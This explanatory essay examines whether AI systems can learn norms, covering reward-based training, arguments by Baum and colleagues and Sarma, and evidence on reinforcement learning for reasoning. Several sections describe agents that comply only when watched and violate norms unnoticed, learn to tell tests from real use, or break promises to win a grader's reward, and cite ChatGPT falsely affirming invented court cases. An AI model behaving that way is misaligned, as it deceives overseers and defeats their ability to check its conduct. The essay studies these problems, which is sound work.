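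Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, since their predictions do not affect the text they see during training. The implications of his view are less clear for models also trained on human feedback. If each word counts as an output, the model learns to choose words that lead to a good answer, which looks more like agency. If the whole answer counts as one output and nothing follows it, the model is more like a system that chooses between slot machines, where one choice does not affect the options that come next. Models that learn by carrying out long tasks, where each step changes what they can do next, fit his account of agency more easily.

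If Butlin is right, the claim about ownership is false in one sense. The program with the reversed sign would have the goal of losing at checkers, which could not be the programmer's goal because the programmer wanted to win. But Butlin uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of success, and having a goal in this sense is much less than being governed by a norm. The Atari player can be wrong about how to get points, but it cannot consider whether points are worth getting. Its designers decided that it would seek them.

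### Upbringing, evolution and manipulation

Those who think machines can learn norms reply that people did not choose their inductive biases or their rewards either. Evolution made sugar pleasant and burns painful, and parents decide what a child will be praised for. If a learner that depended on others for its starting point cannot have standards of its own, then neither can any person. Samuel saw this possibility and said that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers would reject that choice, because they think people's actions can have ordinary causes and still be their own.

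Some defenders of the design view answer that designers, unlike evolution, have intentions. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required for moral agency would lack autonomy, because engineers produced it. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on the person's history. In one of Mele's examples, Ann is a philosopher who has come to value hard work through her own life and choices. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. They now have the same values and work equally hard, but Ann's devotion to work seems to be her own and Beth's does not. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, similarly argues that machines may choose their actions, but designers have predetermined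 the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

The comparison with Beth is weaker than it looks. She had values of her own and could reflect on them, and the brainwashers bypassed that ability. A new network has no values for its designers to override. In this respect it is more like a baby, whose first values also come from outside. The comparison fits better when a company retrains a system that already has settled ways of judging, although one would still have to show that the system could reflect on them.

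Brainwashers know which beliefs they are instilling, but the designers of a learning system often do not. The more the system learns from its data, the less accurate it is to say that its designers predetermined its beliefs. A designer could still predetermine them by training many versions and keeping only those with the desired opinions. Parents also intend their children to become honest, yet most people do not think that a child's honesty is fake because her parents succeeded. A good education can be as deliberate as indoctrination, but we object to indoctrination because it leaves people unable to question what they were taught.

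Another of Mele's examples clarifies the role of intention. A goddess creates a fertilised egg and arranges its atoms so that the person who grows from it will perform a certain action thirty years later. Another person grows from an identical egg that formed by chance, lives an identical life and performs the same action. Some philosophers conclude that neither person is free, and others that both are. It is hard to believe that only the second is free, because their lives are identical. If both had learned to recognise cruelty, they would recognise it equally well.

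Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also concerns responsibility rather than learning, as does the similar argument in a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). A four-year-old can see that a rule is unfair and say why, long before anyone would hold her fully responsible for her actions. So engineered machines might still learn what is blameworthy, even if they can never deserve blame themselves.

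### What the design view still has to show

A trained system would behave differently if its designers had made different choices. A thermometer's reading depends on how the factory made it, but a good thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature. To show that a system only reflects its design, someone would have to establish that the design determines what the system treats as correct and that the world contributes little.

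How far learned behaviour reflects its design depends on the standard being learned. When designers train a forecaster with the Brier score, they choose the scoring rule, but the weather determines which mornings deserve a forecast of 70%. If the designers wrongly believe that it seldom rains, training will correct that mistake in the forecaster. Delphi had no such check on the opinions of the workers who labelled its data. The Cake or Death agent had even less of a check, because its designers could make killing count as right by writing down a number. The design view is therefore much stronger about ethics than about calibration, unless something independent of the designers can also correct their mistakes in moral learning.

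To support the claim about ownership, defenders of the design view need to identify something that a designer's involvement removes but evolution and parents do not. The most promising candidate is the ability to question one's objective. Samuel's program could revise the weights of many features, but it could not consider whether having more pieces was good. A person whose parents taught her that winning is all that matters may come to doubt it, perhaps after seeing how acting on that belief affects her friends. She can judge the belief by her other values, though she did not choose all of those either. Whether a machine could do the same depends on what it has learned and how it uses what it has learned. A machine might lack this ability, but we cannot conclude that it does just because somebody designed it.

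## The case that reward can teach costs but not norms

The design view credits a machine's standards to its designers, which assumes that designers can pass them on. Some critics doubt that reward can pass on norms. In two papers from 2026, *Norms at a Price* and the fuller *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that designers can use reward to penalise breaking a norm but not to rule it out. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, defends the stronger thesis that norms cannot govern a system built entirely on optimisation at all.

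### How a norm differs from a price

Many drivers slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it. The fine works as a price, and a driver in enough of a hurry may decide to pay it. Baum and colleagues think this is acceptable for speed limits, because societies tolerate a little extra risk in exchange for saved time. They think the norm against fraud is different, because the money a fraudster stands to gain is no reason to commit fraud, and doubling the sum does not strengthen the case for it.

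The argument draws on two philosophers. In 1975, Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a father has promised to consider only his son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. The fees at one school would prevent the father from leaving his job to write a book, as he wants to do. His promise requires him to leave the book out of the decision, so he does not have to weigh one against the other. In 1974, Robert Nozick had argued that rights are limits on what people may do, not goals to promote. If they were only goals, a government could imprison one innocent person to prevent the wrongful imprisonment of two others.

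Baum and colleagues apply the idea to an email agent that negotiates a deal for its owner and must not disclose the private content of the messages it handles. The norm covers forwarding, quoting, paraphrasing and attaching, as well as methods nobody has thought of. It also rules out the deal as a reason to disclose anything. But if a message reveals a threat to someone's safety, forwarding it may be right. The norm therefore determines which reasons can override it, and no single number for the badness of disclosure contains that information. Baum and colleagues call the loss of this structure "flattening", a term from *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for designs that compress what would achieve a goal and what is permissible into a single policy.

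It can be hard to tell an excluded reason from an admissible one. If the stalled deal would supply a hospital with medicine, closing it would complete the agent's task but also protect people's health. The agent would need some understanding of what the confidentiality norm is for to decide whether protecting health is an admissible reason to breach it. This supports the claim that a penalty leaves something out, but it also makes exclusion less clear-cut than the fraud example suggests.

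### The premises

Baum and colleagues set out seven premises. The last column of the table sorts them by what it would take to refute them.

| Premise | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Reward-based training shapes a policy only through the reward it gives to behaviour that it scores. | Conceptual, since it follows largely from how they define such training |
| Price | A reward can instil a norm only as a cost of violating it, and an agent chooses by weighing gains against costs. | Conceptual about rewards, empirical about trained agents |
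| Notice | Training charges for a violation only where something registers it, and some violations escape. | Conceptual, with an empirical part |
| Pressure | Training also rewards finished tasks, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation will finish the task. | Empirical |
| Agency | Agents in use mostly act unscored, can tell and influence whether anyone would notice a violation, and meet gains larger than the costs they learned. | Empirical |
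| Exclusion | For some norms, no gain to the task should justify a violation. | Normative |
| Evidence | Relying on an agent to keep those norms requires evidence of what it does unnoticed, and nothing yet supplies it. | Normative about trust, empirical about the evidence |

*The premises of Baum and colleagues, in shortened form.*

The channel and price premises imply that training teaches norms only as costs, which a large enough gain will outweigh. The notice premise adds that training cannot distinguish a policy that always complies from one that complies only where someone would notice a violation. Given the pressure premise, training makes the conditional policy more likely. The agency premise explains why this outcome matters once people deploy agents, and the exclusion and evidence premises explain why it is unacceptable for some norms, such as those against betraying confidences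 or tampering with oversight. For these norms, Baum and colleagues recommend software outside the model that makes the forbidden actions unavailable.

*Norms at a Price* does not claim that trained agents have hidden goals. The argument works even if an agent wants only to finish its assigned task. The paper also does not claim that every trained model complies conditionally, or that no trained network contains anything like a norm. A constraint might emerge inside a network, although nothing in the objective would select for it. The paper compares training to a sieve that the philosopher Elliott Sober described. If the smallest balls in a box happen to be green, the sieve will let only green balls through, but it selects them for being small. Training might likewise produce agents that always comply while selecting them only for passing its checks.

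### The email agent in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a negotiation has stalled and will earn nothing unless the agent forwards a private message. Forwarding it brings a gain g, and costs a penalty F if someone notices, which happens with probability p. The average reward for forwarding is

g − p × F

and complying earns 0, so forwarding pays whenever p is less than g/F. With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 5, it pays when the chance of notice is below one half. With a gain of 12, it pays even when notice is certain, because the agent still comes out 2 ahead.

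Trainers could raise the penalty for disclosure to 100. An agent that is sure it will be caught would then benefit from disclosure only if it gained more than 100, so if no deal in training is worth that much, it would never find disclosure worthwhile there. The argument then depends on the agency premise, that agents meet larger gains in use than they met in training. That seems likely for the sums of money involved, but it is less obvious that a trained agent would treat a deal worth a thousand times as much as a thousand times more rewarding.

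An agent may also learn to tell when someone is watching. Suppose training includes 100 stalled negotiations, each earning a reward of 5 if it closes, and reviewers would notice a disclosure in 80 of them and miss it in the other 20.

| Policy | Total reward, penalty 10 | Total reward, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never forwards | 0 | 0 |
| Always forwards | −300 | −7,500 |
| Forwards only where reviewers would miss it | 100 | 100 |
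| Tries to do the same, but misjudges 10% of cases of each kind | 50 | −670 |

*Invented figures for the email agent.*

No penalty affects an agent that judges perfectly, because it never incurs one, but a heavy penalty can deter an agent with imperfect judgement, since the penalties for a few mistakes outweigh the rewards for all its successes. An agent that could not tell the two kinds of negotiation apart would do best by never forwarding anything. The selection argument therefore depends on the agent's ability to recognise when nobody would notice, which Baum and colleagues expect to improve as systems become more capable.

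It also depends on how training treats failure. If the agent earned 4 for reporting honestly that the deal could not close, the policy that never forwards would earn 400 and the perfect conditional policy 420, so the conditional policy's advantage would fall from 100 to 20. Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for how strongly training rewards finishing a task over stopping or handing it back. Trainers have a reason to keep it high, because otherwise agents give up on tasks they could finish legitimately.

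### Why more testing may not settle it

A harder case is an agent that complies in all 100 training negotiations and starts forwarding messages only after training ends. It receives exactly the same reward as the unconditional agent, so no update based on reward can distinguish them.

The training objective depends on what scoring records, so it can penalise a violation only if scoring registers it. Two policies that comply in every episode where scoring would register a violation incur no penalties, however differently they behave in other episodes. To penalise violations in those other episodes, trainers would first have to register them, and those episodes would then be ones where scoring registers violations.

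People could fill the gap that the failed lie left in the training data by labelling more cases, but they can't do this for unnoticed violations, because they would have to notice a violation to label it. Surveys have a similar problem when the people who evade tax also refuse to answer, because a larger sample won't show what those people would have said.

Trainers can still stage episodes that look unwatched. Baum and colleagues accept that breaking a norm in such a test reveals something about the agent. But they think compliance counts in the agent's favour only if it could not tell the test from real use, and they say no test can check that. Training on the staged episodes could also teach the agent to recognise them. Random audits of real use would make it harder for the agent to know when someone is watching, but it would still learn only a penalty for breaking the norm, weighted by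 the chance of an audit.

Baum and colleagues conclude that behaviour gives no estimate of how often an agent violates norms unnoticed, which seems too strong. Testers can measure how well an agent distinguishes tests from real use, though it might conceal some of this ability. All generalisation relies on assumptions that go beyond the data, so having to assume that behaviour in tests carries over to real use does not make the evidence worthless. Baum and colleagues can reply that ordinary gaps in the data shrink as people collect more, while this assumption becomes less safe as agents improve. Their argument shows that behaviour alone cannot certify unconditional compliance, but not that passing a well-disguised test is no evidence of it.

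### Sarma's incompatibility thesis

Sarma sees the problem in the finished system as well as in its training. One of her examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said that they were. In Sarma's view, it was producing the kind of text that its training favoured, so it neither lied nor malfunctioned. A system governed by a norm of evidence would have stopped when it had no evidence.

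She argues that two capacities are necessary and jointly sufficient for being governed by norms. One is incommensurability, the capacity to treat some boundaries as limits rather than as values to trade. Suppose accuracy adds 100 to a system's reward. A system that maximises its total reward will give up accuracy if doing so adds 101 in user satisfaction. In her view, an infinite penalty for giving up accuracy would not help, because the system would still be comparing totals instead of treating an action as forbidden.

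Apophatic responsiveness is the capacity to stop as soon as a boundary is under threat, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma argues that the alarm that triggers the stop cannot depend on reasoning. A monitor that reasons about whether the system has gone wrong relies on the same capacity that may have failed, and checking that monitor would require another monitor, and so on. The alarm must interrupt directly, as pain makes people pull a hand off a hot stove.

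She then defines constitutive optimisation, in which maximising an objective determines everything a system does, down to each internal step. Such a system turns boundaries into weights, and nothing outside the maximising could halt it. If she is right, training a system to refuse requests only gives refusal a high weight, and greater capability only produces a better imitation of norms. Jahn and colleagues propose a separate module for moral reasoning, which she counts as further support because it manages the optimiser from outside.

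| Question | Baum and colleagues | Sarma |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the problem lie? | In what reward can encode and select for | In any system that optimisation determines completely |
| Could reward-based training leave a real constraint in a network? | Possibly, but behaviour could not show it | No |
| Which norms does the argument cover? | Prices fail for norms that no task gain should outweigh, but may do for speed limits | All norms of belief, inquiry, morality and prudence |

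*The main differences between the two arguments.*

Sarma's second condition is hard to reconcile with her account of norms. She says that norms, unlike rules, apply to situations nobody has listed in advance. But recognising that a harmless-looking paraphrase gives away a secret requires interpretation, and a reflex cannot interpret. If the alarm is allowed to interpret, it can go wrong in the ways her regress argument was meant to exclude. People's sense that something is wrong is also fallible and depends on what they have learned, yet she accepts that norms can govern people.

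### Whether a trained system weighs its reward

Both arguments assume that the form of the training signal carries over into the trained system. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it need not. He considers an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever in the network led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has never acted in order to get the button pressed. Pressing the button itself would reinforce pressing and lead it to tidy up less, so an AI that cares about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone.

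Turner accepts that some learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores far more than any real learner could. He argues that if such a proof applied to people, anyone who could get a large reward from cocaine would eventually travel across the world to take it. He also denies that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people don't try to maximise their number of descendants.

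The email agent might therefore not learn a price from the penalty. The simplest learning rule makes forwarding less likely each time it earns less than usual, until the agent may never consider it. The number 10 was part of the reward function and need not correspond to anything in the network. Similarly, a pupil who loses a mark for writing that 7 + 5 is 13 can learn that the answer is 12, not merely that writing 13 loses a mark. The objection is to the second half of the price premise, that a trained agent chooses by weighing the gains and costs of breaking the norm.

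Baum and colleagues reply that their claim is about what the objective encodes and selects for, and that nothing in the objective selects for a constraint over a price. This defends their argument that training cannot distinguish the two kinds of compliance, but it does not justify the conclusion that training instils norms only as prices. A signal that takes the form of a price could still produce an agent that never weighs whether to violate the norm. Their argument supports the weaker claim that training with reward does not ensure that an agent has learned a norm.

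Turner's argument is a stronger objection to Sarma's thesis. Sarma considers the objection that people are also products of optimisation, and replies that evolution built mechanisms which follow their own logic and do not calculate fitness as they run, so people can still stop at a boundary. But a language model in ordinary use does not calculate its training reward either; it computes probabilities for the next word from weights that training has already set. Sarma stresses that its outputs still come from scores, but a score for a word is not a value that the system trades against other values, and a brain must also turn many graded signals into a single action. Sarma's conclusion follows for systems that maximise an objective at every step, but she has not shown that trained language models are such systems.

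Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. He also says he had not analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Pretraining teaches such a model about rewards before it receives any, so later training could strengthen its representations of them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of this in checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the two were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing a coding task. At a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewarded completion broke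 the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The run included no safety training, so these figures do not describe a released model. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they note that the tendency may depend on context. Turner gives good reason to think that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but this experiment suggests that further training can increase it in some settings. The price premise may therefore be roughly true of some trained agents but not all.

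### Putting the norm first

Another objection denies that reward can teach a norm only as a cost. Designers can score norms and tasks separately and compare options by the norm score first, using task success only to break ties. For example, if a norm forbids a negotiating system from disclosing confidential information, no deal, however large, would outweigh a single disclosure.

Baum and colleagues accept that strictly ordering the objectives keeps other rewards from outweighing norms. But they reply that it imposes the same priorities in every context, which is the problem Knoks and Slavkovik found in an agent with ranked values. They also point out that practical methods pursue the higher objective only within a tolerance, and that the norm score still counts only the violations someone noticed.

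Sarma replies that any such ordering needs a point at which the system stops improving the first value and turns to the second, and that this point shows when it will trade the first away. Her reply fails against a strict ordering, in which the second value only breaks ties in the first. But a strict ordering is hardly usable when outcomes are uncertain. If every ordinary email has a 0.01% chance of accidentally revealing something private, the agent should send no email, so designers have to tolerate some risk for it to do its job.

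Accepting some risk of violating a norm is different from violating it for gain. A discreet secretary accepts the unavoidable risk that her emails will accidentally reveal a secret, but she would not disclose one to close a deal. A limit on the total probability of disclosure does not distinguish accidents from disclosures made for gain, so an agent with such a limit could use its whole allowance to disclose the most profitable secrets.

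### Norms as text

Developers also give models written principles, sometimes with reasons, and editing the text can change a model's behaviour without further training. This looks like a second way a norm could reach a model, so it casts doubt on the channel premise.

Baum and colleagues answer that the text is only an input. What a model does with the text is part of its policy, which they say training has shaped only by scoring behaviour. A model can therefore have a rule in its input without being governed by it. A model that treats a principle as authoritative and one that follows it only when doing so is rewarded will behave the same wherever someone would notice a difference. A model's stated reasoning about the principle does not settle which kind it is, because training can score that reasoning too.

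The claim about scored behaviour fits Baum and colleagues' definition of alignment training, but it does not fit all of a language model's training. The model learns much of what it knows about promises and secrets during pretraining, before it receives any reward. Developers can also train it to reproduce documents that explain norms. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this kind of training attaches no cost to violations, so their argument about costs does not apply to it. They maintain that their argument about notice still applies, because the data contain nothing about unnoticed conduct.

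That is true of the model's own unnoticed conduct, but novels, diaries and confessions describe what people do when nobody is watching, and many explain why it matters. A model could learn from them, much as children learn from stories, that keeping a confidence includes keeping it when nobody would notice. It could also learn that people often fail to. Text could therefore teach a model to represent a norm as something other than a penalty, but experiments on such training are needed to show whether the model adopts the norm or only understands it.

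### How people learn norms

Parents can punish only the lies they discover, yet many children grow up to be honest even when nobody could find them out. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* points out that people start life with few goals and learn most of the others from feedback. If feedback that misses violations could never help instil a norm, it is hard to see how upbringing could succeed. This objection denies the price premise. It also questions the evidence premise, because people trust one another without observing what others do in private.

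Baum and colleagues answer the point about trust by saying that people can rely on a coworker partly because the coworker would suffer if a breach came to light, whereas a trained policy has no lasting interests that a sanction could harm. *Norms at a Price* supports this with David Gauthier's 1986 argument that it can be rational to keep agreements even when cheating would go unnoticed. Gauthier's argument works only if others can read a person's character better than chance and will exclude cheats from future cooperation. Baum and colleagues think trained policies meet neither condition. These replies give reasons to trust machines less than people, but they do not explain why feedback could help teach norms to people and not to machines.

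The effect of a sanction seems to depend on how the learner understands it. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported on Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and the lateness continued after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and came to see lateness as something they could buy. A child who loses a toy for lying and hears how the lie hurt her brother may instead take the punishment as a sign that she did wrong.

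Baum and colleagues could accept this and say that the explanation and the child's concern for her brother teach the norm, while the punishment only draws her attention to it. That would fit Railton's evidence that young children object to rules that adults enforce. The disagreement about machines would then be less about reward than about what a system already understands and cares about when it is rewarded.

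## Whether learning can go beyond what its teachers supplied

If a trained system only reflects its design, it should not be able to do things that neither its designers nor its data supplied. The two sides disagree about what would count as doing so. Samuel could say that although his checkers program outplayed him, it only drew out moves he had in effect put in with the rules and his instructions. Those who think machines learn reply that nobody had put in the moves. Mathematicians also work out what follows from rules they already have, and we call the results discoveries.

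If every consequence of the rules counts as "put in", no achievement could count against the design view. Its defenders can set two fairer tests. One is whether feedback gives a system a new ability or only makes it use more reliably what it had already absorbed from human text. The other is whether a system ever discovers that its teachers' standard was wrong.

### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which had beaten a world champion, learned partly from the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules and the result of each game, but no examples of good moves.

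At each turn, a search looked ahead through possible continuations, guided by a network's guesses about promising moves and the likely winner. Looking ahead usually led the search to better moves than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, so the next search started from better guesses. The finished program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

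According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves developed by human players, and also found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. A related program, AlphaZero, also learned chess without seeing human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) shows that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the activity of its network. Its designers had not supplied those concepts, so the most likely explanation is that they are useful to any player trying to win.

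*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) objects that these programs were not blank slates, because people gave them the rules and a way of representing the game, and chose the search method. This is true, and without those choices the programs might have learned nothing. But the designers would have made the same choices if some popular joseki had been bad moves, and self-play would then have led the program away from them, because the game itself determines which moves are good.

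### Reasoning learned from a checker

Language models are harder to judge because they have read so much human reasoning before they receive any reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in *Nature*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to teach a model to reason through verifiable rewards alone. The researchers started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic without any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right result and the required format.

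The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving the format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

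On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took a vote among several of its answers, well above the average human competitor. An earlier version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that earlier figure. During training the model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly started using "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

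Nobody had told the model to do any of this, but it may have learned from examples in its earlier training data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose. The paper credits the result to potential already in the base model, which the researchers brought out with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

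### Success within many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much of this ability the base models already had. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the invented example below, training helps the model solve one problem but makes it stop solving another.

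| Problem | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| B | 2% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 45% | 96% | 50% |

*Invented figures for two problems.*

The trained model's success rate on a single attempt is nearly three times the base model's, but given many attempts it solves only half as many problems. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could.

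A base model might get some of these answers right by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On 25 such problems from an easier set, it had produced at least one sound argument for 24. On AIME, it had done so for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to reproduce a stronger model's solutions solved problems that its own base model could not. This fits the design view well, since a teacher supplied the new ability.

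But a solution found once in hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it. A student who proves a theorem once in 200 tries, and cannot say which try succeeded, still has something to learn. Reliability also matters more as problems get longer. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 1,024. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, arguing that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into lines of reasoning that the base model did not produce. Whether this counts as a new ability or an old one made reliable depends partly on how many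 attempts the base model is allowed.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt about what reward teaches. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, with five kinds of reward and tested it on a standard set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
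|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| An answer chosen because it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

*Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Shao and colleagues.*

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues trace part of it to a habit of writing out calculations as computer code, without running the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. At those rates, using code more often would raise the score only to about 58%, so the change of habit could explain the whole gain only if the answers with code also improved.

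*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations. The first is that the training method limits the size of each change in a way that favours what the model already tended to do. The second is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The third is that strong models improve under random rewards for some other reason, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt carries information even when the reward does not. When researchers trained a model on meaningless strings with random rewards, the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

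These results should make people cautious about crediting reward with every improvement that follows it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the scores in several such papers, including this one, and the models' official or standardised scores. If researchers underrate a model before training, some of the apparent gain may come from the way they tested it. But on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models' training text, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other kinds changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points in the first version of Shao and colleagues' paper. Llama and OLMo models also gained little or nothing from most of the uninformative rewards. On this evidence, uninformative rewards can bring out what a particular model already has, but they are a poor substitute for rewards that depend on whether answers are right.

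### Longer training and harder problems

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by researchers at NVIDIA, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found something similar with a logic puzzle that pretraining had probably covered less than mathematics and code. It also warns that pass@k changes with the settings used to generate answers.

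Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify one reason why ordinary training often fails to extend what a model can solve. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all receive a reward of 0, the group average is 0, and so is every advantage. The model therefore learns nothing from the reward on questions beyond its ability. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of each model's ability, then showed the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near that edge before returning to training with reward. They did this three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points.

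A defender of the design view could fairly say that a teacher supplied the missing ideas, but the teacher did so for very few problems, and the models went on to solve others. Human education often works this way, and we do not usually say that a pupil who needed 20 worked examples has learned only those examples.

Scale also matters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights, far more than most of the models in these experiments. The share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success on single attempts kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening", but they describe even the discoveries as patterns that had been dormant since pretraining. If a model fails 1,024 times before training and succeeds afterwards, calling the ability dormant doesn't explain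 the change unless there is other evidence of that ability in the earlier model.

Researchers have looked inside networks for evidence that training adds something new, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that played no detectable part in reasoning early in training but did by the end. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training mostly amplifies patterns set in its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents its own arithmetic errors. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training appeared to teach a model to solve 29 problems, but the base model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much longer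 training brought modest further gains.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a tentative consensus that whether a model can learn more than its teachers supplied depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Training mostly makes success more frequent on tasks where the model already succeeds sometimes, but it may produce something new on tasks near the limit. Most of the evidence still comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so their limits may not be limits of the method.

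### The mathematics results of 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections cannot plausibly account for so large a rise.

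Given this progress, it is hard to argue that trained systems remain below the level of their individual teachers, since few mathematicians could solve problems from so many fields. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so a high score does not show that a system went beyond what people collectively knew. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from reward and how much from larger models or better data.

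Open problems are a better test. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

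Mathematicians have not independently verified the claims. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification.

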